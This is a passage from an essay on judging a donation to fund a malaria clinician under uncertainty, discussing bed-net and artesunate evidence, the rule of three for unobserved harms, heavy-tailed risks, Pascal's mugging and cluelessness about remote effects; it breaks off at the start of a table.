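Smaller trials can leave the total effect on deaths uncertain. In two trials with 25,389 participants, the death rate was a third lower with insecticide-treated nets than with untreated ones. But the confidence interval ran from 64% lower to 23% higher, so on those trials alone the insecticide might have increased deaths.

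### When the follow-up ends

GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (2021) notes that most of the net trials lasted between six months and two years. In the 1990s some researchers worried that nets might only postpone some deaths until after a trial ended. Children in places with a lot of malaria build up immunity through repeated infection. If a net delayed that immunity, a child who would have died at two might die at seven instead, and a two-year trial would count the child as saved.

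*Mosquito Net Use in Early Childhood and Survival to Adulthood in Tanzania* (Fink et al., 2022) reports a 22-year study of 6,706 children born between 1998 and 2000. At regular visits, the researchers asked whether each child had slept under a treated net. In 2019, with the help of village leaders and mobile phones, they established for 89% of the children whether they were still alive. The average child contributed 16 years of observation.

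Children who had used treated nets at half or more of the early visits had a 43% lower death rate than the rest (hazard ratio 0.57). From age five to adulthood the hazard ratio was 0.93, whereas it should have been well above 1 if nets merely postponed deaths.

The confidence interval for that later period is wide, from 0.58 to 1.49, so the study does not rule out that some deaths were only postponed. But postponement is unlikely to cancel the benefit, because only about 2% of the children who reached five died later in the study. Raising that risk by 49%, the upper limit of the interval, would add about ten deaths per 1,000 children, which is less than the gain over two years in the randomised trials.

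However, the comparison was not randomised, because families decided whether to use nets. Parents who hang a net every night may also be quicker to take a feverish child to a clinic. Fink and colleagues adjusted for income, education, village and distance to a health facility, but acknowledge that other differences may remain.

The unadjusted death rates in the Tanzanian study give a reason for caution. Children who never used a treated net died at a rate of 14.9 per 1,000 a year, those who always did at 6.3, and those who sometimes did at 3.5. Nets cannot explain why the last group had the lowest rate. Part of the reason must be that a child needed at least two visits, one with a net and one without, to be counted in that group, so a child who died after the first visit could never be in it. The randomised trials are therefore a better guide to the size of the early benefit, and the Tanzanian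 study is most useful for what happened after age five.

Later deaths are unlikely to reverse the conclusion about the clinician, because the treatment would have to cause five or more deaths among its patients after the records stopped. Delayed immunity is also less of a concern than with nets, because the clinician treats people who have already been infected. If two of the five survivors died of something else a year later, the donation would have added fewer years of life but still done good. No follow-up of patients can measure effects on later generations.

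### People nobody counted

The doctors in Okeke's experiment came from a national service scheme that posts new graduates around Nigeria. Each would presumably have worked somewhere else that year, most likely in a hospital, and nobody compared the deaths there. The experiment measured the benefit of adding a doctor to a rural health centre, but the net benefit to Nigeria of moving one there is smaller, and possibly negative, because the other workplace loses that doctor.

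This limit could reverse the judgment about funding the clinician. If the clinician would have averted six deaths in a government post that now stays empty, the donation causes one more death than it averts. A perfect trial in the new district would still show five deaths averted. Infant deaths appeared to rise in the Ugandan villages that lost their government health worker, and researchers noticed this only because they had surveyed whole villages rather than just the NGO's patients.

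### When the comparison group is affected

A trial measures the difference in deaths between two groups, so anything that changes deaths in the comparison group changes the result. Bed nets protect neighbours in the comparison group by killing mosquitoes that would otherwise have bitten them.

*Spatial Effects of Permethrin-Impregnated Bed Nets on Child Mortality* (Jarvis, Multerer and colleagues, 2019) examined whether bed nets also protect nearby households without them. It used data from a trial in northern Ghana in the 1990s, which supplied nets to 48 of 96 areas and found 17% fewer child deaths there. The researchers redrew the boundaries so that households just outside the net areas counted as having nets. If those households had gained nothing from their neighbours' nets, adding them should have diluted the estimated benefit. Instead the estimated benefit grew, up to a distance of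 about 400 metres. Among households without nets, deaths relative to the expected number rose by 1.7% for every additional 100 metres from the nearest household with nets.

The 17% therefore probably understates the effect of nets, because some of the comparison children were partly protected too. In the clinician's case, a benefit that also reaches the comparison group makes the clinician look less useful than they are, so it cannot overturn a favourable verdict.

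Harm to the comparison group makes a trial overstate a program's benefit. Imagine two districts that would each have ten malaria deaths. A charity hires a clinician away from the second to work in the first, and deaths fall to five in the first and rise to 15 in the second. A trial comparing the districts would show a difference of ten deaths, twice the real benefit to the first district, even though the total across both is still 20.

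A harm that falls equally on both groups does not show up in the comparison between them. If careless prescribing bred drug-resistant parasites that spread through both districts, deaths would rise equally in each and the difference would stay the same. Either kind of harm, if large enough, could reverse the conclusion. Choosing sites far apart, as Okeke did to stop patients crossing between groups, reduces the problem but does not help with harms that spread across a whole country.

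### Outcomes other than death

A death count also leaves out pain, disability, schooling and income. *Effectiveness of rectal artesunate as pre-referral treatment for severe malaria in children* (Hetzel, Okitawutshu and colleagues, 2022) reports on children in three countries where health authorities were introducing artesunate suppositories, which a village health worker can give before sending a child to hospital. In Uganda, 0.4% of the children who received the drug died within about a month, compared with 0.6% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be chance. But 10% of the treated children were ill at the end of the month, compared with 21% of the untreated children, agap that death rates alone would not have shown. The drug may not explain that gap, because most of the untreated children had fallen ill before it arrived and something else may have changed in the meantime.

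The damage can also be unrelated to health. Deserranno and colleagues also found that school attendance fell in the Ugandan villages where the NGO cut infant deaths but schools opened less often.

Effects not reflected in death rates would have to be both serious and common to outweigh the five lives the clinician saves. Malaria may leave some of the five survivors disabled, but good treatment should also spare some of the other patients from disability. Counting these effects probably wouldn't change the donor's choice between funding the clinician and keeping the money. It might change her choice between the clinician and a charity that restores sight, since most of what that charity achieves would not show up in a death rate.

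### The next place

Deaton and Cartwright retell Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that learns from long experience that the farmer's arrival means food. One Christmas morning the farmer wrings its neck. They add that a randomised trial would have led the chicken to the same conclusion. It needed to understand why the farmer fed it.

A treatment usually works only in combination with other things, called support factors. Paying parents to send their children to school does little where there is no school nearby. Across 29 estimates, the effect of such payments on attendance ranges from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38.

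Artesunate suppositories may have had this problem. In an earlier randomised trial they reduced deaths from severe malaria by 26%, but Hetzel and colleagues found no survival benefit when health workers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria and Uganda used them routinely. A suppository only gives a child more time to reach a hospital and get a full course of treatment. In Nigeria, 41% of the children were known to have reached one, and none of those treated in the hospitals the researchers monitored received the recommended follow-up drugs before going home.

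In Nigeria, 19.7% of children who received the drug died, compared with 7.7% of those who did not. Watson, Peto and White (2023), in *The CARAMAL study could not assess the effectiveness of rectal artesunate*, argue that nothing about the drug's effect can be inferred from this. Health workers probably gave scarce suppositories to the sickest children, and the COVID-19 pandemic may have changed who sought care and when. Watson and colleagues object that the World Health Organization halted the introduction of the drug in January 2022 because of the findings. Their criticism is persuasive, and it applies to the claim of no benefit as well as to any claim of harm. But they accept that the study exposed serious weaknesses in getting children to hospital, which is what a donor planning to pay for the drug would most need to know.

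The benefit of nets seems to have held up better outside trials. In *Net Benefits*, Lim, Fullman and colleagues (2011) analysed household surveys from many countries and found lower child mortality where more families had nets. In *African Malaria Control Programs Deliver ITNs*, Eisele and Steketee (2011) concluded that national programmes had achieved what the trials predicted. A net depends on less than a suppository does, since it doesn't require hospital treatment afterwards. But its insecticide must be able to kill the local mosquitoes, and resistance has spread since the trials, the last of which took place in 2001. Pryce and colleagues judged that the evidence on resistance was not strong enough to lower their confidence in the benefit, but they could not say how much difference resistance makes.

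The clinician needs drugs, tests, a way to get patients to the clinic and somewhere to send the worst cases. If the drugs run out, the 50 patients with no other good care have the same 20% risk of death as before, and the $30,000 achieves nothing for them. The other 50 severe cases would have had good care elsewhere, with a 10% risk. If they come to the new clinic instead because it is closer, their risk may rise to 20%, which would mean five more deaths. A clinician who averts five deaths in one district could therefore cause five in another, so the donor should find out who will supply the drugs before she relies on a result from somewhere else.

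## Rare harms that have not yet been observed

Suppose the charity has found a reliable supplier, but the clinician's main drug is new. Researchers have given it to 3,000 patients, and it has killed none of them. The clinician will give it to all 2,000 of the year's malaria patients.

The absence of observed harm is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Artesunate causes a serious allergic reaction in about one of every 3,000 treatments, according to *Post-treatment haemolysis in African children with hyperparasitaemic falciparum malaria* (Fanello, Onyamboko and colleagues, 2017). A clinician who gave it to 2,000 patients would have about an even chance of never seeing the reaction.

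### The rule of three

If a drug kills each patient with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n patients escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated the advice for surgeons who were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations, and recommended the rule for samples of more than 30.

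In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) revisit an example from the 1983 paper. Radiologists know that an established contrast agent, a substance that makes organs easier to see on a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The upper limit is 3 ÷ 167, or 1.8%, so the new agent could be 12 times as dangerous as the old one. If it were exactly as dangerous, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

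For the donor's new drug, the upper limit is one death in 1,000 patients. At that rate, the drug would kill an average of two of the clinician's 2,000 patients, while the clinician prevents five deaths. The donation would still do more good than harm unless each fatal event killed more than 2.5 people, as might happen if a contaminated injection gave a patient an infection that spread to the family. The drug would kill as many people as the clinician saves if it killed one in 400 patients. To put the upper limit below that rate, researchers would need to observe about 1,200 patients with no deaths.

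The rule assumes that the patients' risks are independent. Suppose the danger is a contaminated batch, and the 3,000 patients' doses came from 60 batches of 50. The researchers have then tested only 60 independent risks, so up to 5% of batches could be deadly.

The donor can also overestimate the risk by adding the upper limits for separate side effects. If she fears three different fatal reactions and adds their limits, she gets three deaths per 1,000 patients, or six among the clinician's 2,000, and the donation looks harmful. But if none of 3,000 patients died from any of the three reactions, the upper limit for all three together is still one in 1,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining limits from the rule compounds their pessimism.

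### The rate to use in an expected value

The upper limit is a poor number for an expected-value calculation, because the true rate is probably lower. The donor needs the average of the possible rates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she has a credence of 90% that the drug never kills anyone and 10% that it kills one patient in 1,000. The chance that it kills the next patient is then 0.1 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000, so among 2,000 patients she should expect 0.2 deaths rather than two.

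Using the upper limit is not even reliably cautious, because it can make a danger look smaller. Smith, who described the optimizer's curse with Winkler, had a newborn daughter, Casey, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. About 13,000 babies had already taken the test, all with correct negative results. The rule of three allows a false-positive rate of up to 3 in 13,000, which would give Casey just under a 2% chance of having the disorder. Winkler and his co-authors instead used an average rate of one in 14,000, based on the test record and what medical experts told them, and got 5.3%, almost three times as high.

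The difficulty is that a clean record alone does not determine the average. It also depends on the donor's prior for the rate. The best-known choice treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand, which leads to Laplace's rule:

average rate = (events + 1) ÷ (patients + 2)

With no deaths in 3,000 patients, a uniform prior gives an estimated death rate of 1 in 3,002, or about 0.67 expected deaths among the clinician's 2,000 patients. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone who wants to assume little, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100% and gives about half as many expected deaths.

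| Patients so far, none killed | Expected deaths among 2,000: at the upper limit | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 3,000 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

After 3,000 patients, the choice of prior does not affect the donor's decision, because both averages are far below five. After 300, it determines the decision, because the drug is expected to kill more people than the clinician saves under Laplace's rule but fewer under the Jeffreys prior.

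Winkler and colleagues think both priors are unrealistic, because each gives a 50% chance that a drug harms more than half of the people who take it. For the new contrast agent, they base their prior on what radiologists know about the old one. It has an average of 0.15%, the old agent's rate, and gives a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the average falls to 0.022%, so the new agent looks about seven times safer than the old. Laplace's rule gives 0.59% for the same record, which makes the new agent look about four times as dangerous as the old.

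Their prior is also debatable. It has the weight of only 28 patients, so 167 uneventful cases lower the average a lot. A radiologist who was confident that the two agents are chemically alike might give the prior the weight of 5,000 patients, and then the average would fall only from 0.150% to 0.145%. So the donor should ask what effects similar drugs have had and how similar they are. She could also limit the harm without settling the question. If the 1,900 patients with milder malaria took an older, well-tested drug instead, the expected deaths from the new one would fall from 0.67 to 0.03 by Laplace's rule, and the number of deaths averted would still be five.

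### Anaemia that appeared weeks after treatment

Artesunate has a side effect that its largest trials did not find. One to three weeks after treatment, when the parasites have gone and the patient seems to have recovered, large numbers of red blood cells can break down at once. Doctors call this delayed haemolysis, and it can cause severe anaemia.

Kurth, Develoux and colleagues (2017) recount in *Severe malaria in Europe* that a doctor in Japan described a case in 2002 and that a series of European cases followed in 2011. By then the World Health Organization (WHO) had made artesunate the first choice for severe malaria. *Treatment for Severe Malaria*, a report on a 15-month-old patient, points out that the trials in children had looked mostly for immediate side effects. The main death count in AQUAMAT, the large African trial, included only deaths in hospital.

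Briggs and Arguin (2013), in *Published Reports of Delayed Hemolytic Anemia After Treatment with Artesunate*, collected 19 published cases for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. All but one of the patients were adults, and all had caught malaria while travelling. Twelve needed blood transfusions, and all recovered. Briggs and Arguin thought malaria itself was the more likely cause, since doctors had seen prolonged anaemia after older drugs too, and no study had compared patients who took artesunate with those who did not.

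Nobody had reported a case in the United States, where 39 patients received artesunate through a CDC programme in 2010. By the rule of three, finding no cases among 39 patients is consistent with a rate of up to about 8%. Even that limit assumes doctors had checked for the condition, and a patient who felt well might never return for a blood test. The CDC began asking doctors to follow patients for four weeks.

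France had set up a surveillance programme when it introduced the drug in 2011. In *Delayed-Onset Hemolytic Anemia in Patients with Travel-Associated Severe Malaria Treated with Artesunate*, Jauréguiberry, Thellier and colleagues (2015) found the condition in 21 (27%) of the 78 patients whom doctors had followed for long enough. Most cases were mild. Only one of the 21 needed a late transfusion, and no one died of a side effect. The condition was common but had escaped notice because few people had looked for it at the right time.

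Most researchers now favour an explanation that links the side effect to the reason artesunate works so well. The drug kills young parasites inside red blood cells. The spleen then removes the dead parasites and returns the cells to the blood, but the cells survive only another week or two. A patient who began with very many parasites therefore loses very many cells within a few days.

It was less clear whether this mattered for African children, who make up most of the patients. To test this, Fanello's team randomly assigned 217 children in Kinshasa to artesunate or quinine. The team chose children who had many parasites but not severe malaria, because withholding the better drug from severely ill children would have been unethical. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, fell by at least 10% after the first week in ten children on artesunate and nine on quinine. One child,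 on artesunate, needed a late transfusion, but he probably also had a bacterial infection.

A later study of severely ill children was less reassuring. Carret, Sossou and colleagues (2025), in *Post-artesunate Delayed Hemolysis in African Children With Severe Malaria*, found delayed haemolysis in 76 of 332 children in Benin, or 23%. Their definition was broad, since a 10% rise in an enzyme released by damaged cells was enough to meet it. But about a fifth of the 76 had a serious complication such as severe anaemia or an infection, compared with 2% of the others. All the children received artesunate, so the study cannot show how many would have had the same problems on quinine.

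WHO (2013) kept recommending artesunate in its *Information Note on Delayed Haemolytic Anaemia*. Trials had shown that artesunate saved more lives than quinine, and WHO knew of no deaths from the delayed haemolysis. It asked countries to improve their systems for reporting side effects. WHO (2022), in its *Guidelines for malaria*, describes the haemolysis as "a predictable event related to the life-saving effect of artesunate", and the August 2025 edition still recommends the drug.

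The absence of deaths in the French study could not alone have justified this. With 78 patients, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the late death rate at 3.8%, which is more than the 2.4 percentage points by which artesunate lowered mortality compared with quinine in Africa. The Benin study is more informative because the researchers recorded no deaths after day 14 among the 323 children they followed to day 28, which puts the limit at about 0.9%. However, another 14 children missed the last visit, and some may have died.

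Those children also had a hospital with a blood supply. About 2% of them needed a transfusion two weeks or more after treatment. In the worst case, all of these children would have died in a district with no blood, and their deaths would nearly cancel artesunate's advantage over quinine. The true loss would be smaller, because some would have survived without a transfusion and anaemia also follows quinine treatment. But the donor still has reason to ask where the clinician's patients could get a transfusion, and whether anyone will see them again after they go home. Jaita, Madsalae and colleagues (2023), in *Post-Artesunate Delayed Hemolysis*, recommend weekly blood counts for four weeks.

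### Harms with no finite average

So far each rare event has had a fixed size. Some harms, such as epidemics, vary enormously in size, so the expected loss depends on how fast the probability falls as the harm grows. The table below uses invented numbers for an action that has a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills ten people, and smaller chances of accidents that kill a hundred, a thousand and so on up to a billion. Each entry is the number of deaths multiplied by the probability of that accident.

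| Deaths in the accident | Each tenfold larger accident is 100 times rarer | 10 times rarer | 5 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 1 billion | almost 0 | 0.01 | 2.56 |
| Total, all nine sizes | 0.011 | 0.09 | 5.11 |

When larger accidents are 100 times rarer, the donor can ignore all but the smallest. When they are only five times rarer, the expected loss exceeds the five deaths that the clinician averts. Half of that loss comes from an accident with a probability of about one in 390 million, which no one could test against a record of past cases. If the table continued without end, the total expected loss in each of the last two columns would grow without limit.

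Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme outcomes are much more likely than under a bell curve. A standard example is the power law, in which the chance of a loss greater than x is (m ÷ x)^α, where m is the smallest possible loss. If α is greater than 1, the average loss is m × α ÷ (α − 1). With α at 1.5 the average is three times the smallest loss, and with α at 1.01 it is 101 times. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. A small error in estimating α can therefore greatly change the expected loss. Past losses also usually average less than the expected loss, because most records are too short to include the disasters that account for much of it.

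The economist Martin Weitzman applied this to climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asked how much people should give up now so that a future society, which warming may have made much poorer, can consume one more unit of goods. An extra unit is worth more to a poor society than to a rich one, and in the usual formula its value rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero.

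If future growth followed a bell curve whose spread we knew, the probability of poverty would fall fast enough with its severity to keep the expected value of the extra unit of consumption finite. But we have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for that uncertainty gives the curve heavier tails, so the probability of growth far below average shrinks only as a power of the distance from the average. The value of the extra unit rises exponentially with that distance, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value is infinite however many observations we have. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

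Weitzman did not conclude that people should sacrifice everything they have. An economist can avoid the infinity by limiting how bad the worst outcome can be, for instance by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation. Weitzman argued that the recommended sacrifice then depends heavily on that limit, which ordinary data can hardly determine.

William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result needs both a heavy enough tail and a value of consumption that rises without limit as consumption nears zero. If either is missing, the expected loss is finite. He thought the second assumption implausible because it implies that people should pay almost any price to remove a tiny risk of losing everything, such as the risk from a very large asteroid. Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions, but a finite loss can raise the same problem.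 The last column of the table stops at a billion deaths, and the rarest accident still contributes half of the total.

### Ruin

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues make a different argument in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), based on losses that make recovery impossible. A gambler who loses everything cannot win it back, so an average over many bets is no use to him once he is bankrupt. If an action carries a probability p of ruin each time, the chance of surviving n repetitions is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same expression as in the rule of three. At a risk of one in 1,000, the chance of surviving is 37% after 1,000 repetitions and under 1% after 5,000.

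Taleb and his co-authors conclude that people should not weigh costs against benefits in the ordinary way when a harm could spread through a whole system and could not be undone. They would require whoever proposes such an action to show that it is safe. They apply this rule to genetically modified crops, which can spread. They accept ordinary risk management for local harms, among which they include accidents at small-scale nuclear plants.

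The argument about repetition is sound, but it assumes that the risk stays the same. If the risk starts at one in 1,000 and people learn enough from each repetition to halve it, the total risk never exceeds one in 500, however many times they repeat the action. Refusing to act may also carry a risk of ruin. A society that rejects a new crop because it might spread could later face a plant disease that only that crop resists. When every option carries some chance of ruin, a rule that forbids all such actions gives no guidance, and people have to compare the probabilities.

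### One clinician and a programme for millions

Most of the harm that one clinician can do directly is local. A drug that does not spread can kill only the people who take it, so the deaths cannot exceed 2,000. An accident that killed every patient would need a probability of one in 400 to cancel the expected benefit of five deaths averted, and nothing in the history of medical practice suggests a probability near that high. The dismal theorem and the argument about ruin therefore do not apply here, and the donor can use an average rate from similar drugs.

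Two kinds of harm can travel further: infections that patients catch at the clinic, and drug resistance, which spreads from place to place once parasites have acquired it. A single clinician adds very little to the risk of resistance because so many other people use the same drugs. In the Benin study, 10% of guardians mentioned that their child had already taken malaria drugs, but blood tests found such drugs in 90% of the children. Carret and colleagues think this widespread earlier treatment has probably contributed to resistance to artemisinins, the family of drugs that includes artesunate.

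If a new drug kills one person in 50,000 and saves one in 400, a programme that gives it to ten million people will cause about 200 deaths and avert 25,000. The programme will cause more deaths than the clinician, but the balance of harm and benefit per person is the same, so its size alone doesn't make it a worse choice.

A programme's size matters when its harms are connected. A mistake in a clinician's stock affects one district, whereas a mistake in the formula affects all ten million people at once. Mass use of a drug can also produce resistance that outlasts the programme and harms people who never took part. Parasites resistant to chloroquine, once the standard malaria drug, spread across Africa in the late twentieth century, and more children died of malaria as a result. This was a disaster but not ruin in Taleb's sense, because other drugs eventually replaced chloroquine.

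Gene drives, which have been proposed for use against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, come closer to what Taleb has in mind. A gene drive is a genetic change that mosquitoes pass to more than the usual half of their offspring, so it can spread through a wild population from a small release. It may cross borders and could be impossible to recall. It may well be unable to cause a catastrophe, but researchers cannot establish that by watching 3,000 mosquitoes in a cage, because the harm they worry about arises only after the gene has spread.

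A large programme for an ordinary drug can find rare harms that a single clinic could miss, as long as somebody records them. After three million patients without a fatal reaction, the upper limit on the risk of one is one in a million. Health authorities can also start with part of the population, as they did in the malaria vaccine pilots, to learn about a rare side effect before everyone is exposed to it.

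### Ignoring very small probabilities

Suppose a stranger tells the donor that he will use magical powers to save a quadrillion lives in another galaxy if she gives him the $30,000. She thinks he is almost certainly lying, but allows a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth. The expected value of paying him is then 1,000 lives, compared with five for the clinician. If she lowers her credence to one in a quadrillion, he can restore the expected value by promising a thousand times as many lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in a dialogue two years later. Unlike Pascal's wager, which involves an infinite reward, it needs only a very large finite one.

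One response is that the donor's credence should fall faster than the promise grows. Anyone can easily add zeros to a promise, so a larger number is not evidence of greater powers. Karnofsky's adjustment has this effect when the prior is a bell curve. With a heavy-tailed prior, enormous outcomes may stay probable enough to dominate the expected value, which would leave the donor's problem unsolved.

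A simpler proposal is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, because that is roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the next day, and such a man doesn't worry about it. Bradley Monton defends a version of the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), calling it Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The rule gives a reason to refuse the mugger, and it matches how most people live.

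The threshold is hard to justify, and the result depends on what the donor counts as one risk. If a drug kills one patient in 50,000, the risk to each patient is below Buffon's threshold, so a clinician could ignore it 2,000 times. Yet the chance that at least one of those 2,000 patients dies is 4%, far above the threshold. In the programme for ten million people, someone who ignored the risk to each person would leave out about 200 deaths that are almost certain to happen. The problem is worse when outcomes are described in more detail. A possible outcome in Feldman's sense is a complete account of how the coming century will go. Each one has a probability far below any sensible threshold, and ignoring them all would leave nothing to compare.

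The donor could avoid part of this by applying the threshold to her whole plan and to broad kinds of outcome, such as "the drug kills someone". But the risks from separate plans also add up. If 10,000 donors each accept a one-in-20,000 risk of causing the same catastrophe, the threshold lets each of them ignore it, yet together they have a 39% chance of causing it. The threshold also makes her indifferent between two drugs that are identical except that one has a one-in-20,000 chance of killing the patient. She could use small probabilities to break ties, but she would still ignore the risk if the more dangerous drug were a cent cheaper.

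Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) that the problem goes beyond the choice of threshold. Suppose the donor can save five lives for certain. She is then offered a 99% chance of saving 50 instead, then a 98% chance of saving 500, and so on, with each offer 1% less likely to succeed than the last but saving ten times as many people. Each looks better than the one before. After 917 steps the chance of saving anyone falls below one in 10,000, and Buffon's threshold makes the new offer worthless. Yet the previous offer was worth more than all the earlier ones, and the new one is almost as likely to succeed and would save ten times as many people. If she rejects any such cut-off and accepts every step, she gives up five certain lives for an offer that will almost certainly save no one. The only other way out is to deny that if A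 is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each offer could then be better than the last without the final one being better than the first.

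## Remote effects that could as easily go either way

The donor can be almost certain that funding the clinician will lead to some terrible events that would not otherwise have happened, and just as certain that it will prevent others. The five survivors will change which other people are born, and over the centuries those people will commit murders, invent medicines and start or stop wars. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold does not help, because the chance of such effects is close to 100%. The donor cannot tell whether the good effects will outweigh the bad.

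### Lenman's argument

The earlier case of the doctor and Hitler's ancestor comes from James Lenman's story about a bandit. In about 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a man named Richard raids a village and kills everyone he finds except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Hitler, so Hitler's crimes against millions of people are among the consequences of Richard's mercy.

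Angie may not have been unusual in being an ancestor of Hitler. In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, Shiller notes that Hitler's family tree has about 2¹⁰⁰ places in her generation, a number with 31 digits. Far fewer people were alive, so each ancestor must fill a great many places. Shiller infers that most people of that time who had any descendants in the twentieth century were ancestors of Hitler.

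A handout from an ethics course, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, sets out Lenman's argument against consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an action right or wrong. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. An action that affects who will exist typically has enormous consequences that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most important actions affect who will exist, and a great many trivial ones help to cause actions that do.
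3. The foreseeable consequences of all these actions are therefore a drop in the ocean of their actual consequences.
4. According to consequentialism, the right action is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. If consequentialism is true, we can therefore hardly ever know whether an important action is right.
6. Starting the Holocaust affected who would exist, so if consequentialism is true, we can hardly know whether Hitler acted wrongly.
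7. We do know that he acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false.

The first three steps also matter to people who reject consequentialism. Greaves notes that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, and the donor wants her $30,000 to do good whatever else she believes about ethics.

The second step depends on how easily a small act changes who is born. A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, and MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, think a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one fertilises the egg. They estimate that an act has probably altered a conception once it has slightly changed 700,000 days of people's lives, with each person's day counted separately. A single drive to the supermarket may not change that many.

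Their figure looks too cautious. They assume that each person has one child on average, and a life of 70 years has about 25,000 days, so an act that affects 25,000 days of people's lives should on average affect one day on which somebody conceives a child. If the clinician's treatment changes two weeks in the life of one adult for each of the 2,000 patients, it affects 28,000 days. The clinician will therefore probably change who is born within the year, even without counting the effects of the five survivors. A different child will later marry someone different, have different children and affect other people's days, so the changes multiply.

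### Whether the effects fade

G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that an action's effects become unimportant with time, because later events depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whatever the person did. J. J. C. Smart wrote in 1973 that remote effects approach zero "like the furthermost ripples on a pond". Moore offered the idea hesitantly, and people then knew little about genetics.

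Greaves rejects the idea that an act's effects shrink over time like ripples. An act that changes who is conceived replaces one whole life with another, and the difference between what those two people would do in their lifetimes usually matters far more than helping a woman across a road. The number of such replacements also grows from one generation to the next.

The effects might still fade if history hardly depended on which individuals exist. Tolstoy thought that even Napoleon made no difference to history, and the MIT handout mentions the possibility that the Holocaust would have happened without Hitler. Cowen (2006), in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, finds it implausible that Hitler, Lenin and Mao made so little difference. He adds that Lenman's argument needs only a few such people. The argument holds even if most small changes have no lasting effect, as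 long as some of them alter one of those few births.

Shiller defends fading more carefully. If someone puts the three of diamonds on top of a deck and then shuffles fairly, every card still has the same chance of ending up on top. Perhaps a hundred generations of chance events have the same effect on history. Sparing Angie would then have raised the probability that Hitler himself would be born, since he had to descend from her, without changing the probability that someone just like him would be born.

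Shiller measures an act's importance by how much it changes the probabilities of broad outcomes, such as a genocide in the next century. If chance events are common, every act leaves open an enormous number of possible futures. He argues that two very large sets of futures will contain almost the same share with a genocide, just as two very large random samples of voters will contain almost the same share of conservatives.

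Shiller's argument works only if nature involves real chance, not just events that look random to us. It also assumes that the futures an act leaves open resemble a random sample of all possible futures, which a critic could well deny. Even if he is right on both points, only the probabilities are the same across acts, and the future that actually follows may still be disastrous. His argument therefore gives the donor a reason to judge by probabilities, but it does not show that the actual remote effects of her gift will be small.

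### Whether the effects cancel

Greaves uses a random walk to answer another possibility, that remote effects are large and numerous but cancel out, so that the five averted deaths determine which option is better. In a random walk, a walker repeatedly tosses a fair coin, stepping right for heads and left for tails. The average final position over many walks is the starting point, but a typical walker does not finish there.

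If the walker is d steps from the start, the next toss makes the distance d + 1 or d − 1, and the average of the two squares is

[(d + 1)² + (d − 1)²] ÷ 2 = d² + 1

Each toss therefore adds 1 to the average squared distance. After n tosses the average square is n, and a typical distance is √n.

Suppose that each remote effect of the donation is one life gained or lost with equal probability, and that the effects are independent. A million of them will typically leave a net difference of 1,000 lives. All but a thousandth of the effects have cancelled, but the remainder is still 200 times as large as the clinician's benefit. With 100 million effects, a larger share cancels, but the typical remainder grows to 10,000 lives. If the effects are not independent, as when one dictator causes many deaths, the remainder will tend to be larger still.

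Greaves lists Cowen among the philosophers who rely on remote effects cancelling out, at least for important actions. Cowen himself is more guarded and writes that we cannot count on even most small changes to cancel out.

### The reply from expected value

Greaves accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one action will turn out better than another, but she denies that the donor needs more confidence than that. Jackson's doctor could choose well among three drugs while knowing that one of the others would work better, and the donor can likewise compare expected values.

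Take a possible dictator who would do harm of size D. Let p be the probability that he comes to power if the donor funds the clinician but not if she keeps the money, and let q be the probability of the reverse. This possibility changes the difference in expected value between funding and not funding by

(q × D) − (p × D) = (q − p) × D

If p and q are equal, the change is zero, however large D is. If the same holds for every remote effect, the expected difference depends only on the foreseeable effects. For the clinician, that difference is five deaths averted.

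The table combines those five deaths with remote effects that are each one life in size and equally likely to be good or bad. The typical net effect is the standard deviation.

| Number of remote effects | Typical net effect, in lives | Chance that funding turns out better | Expected difference, in lives |
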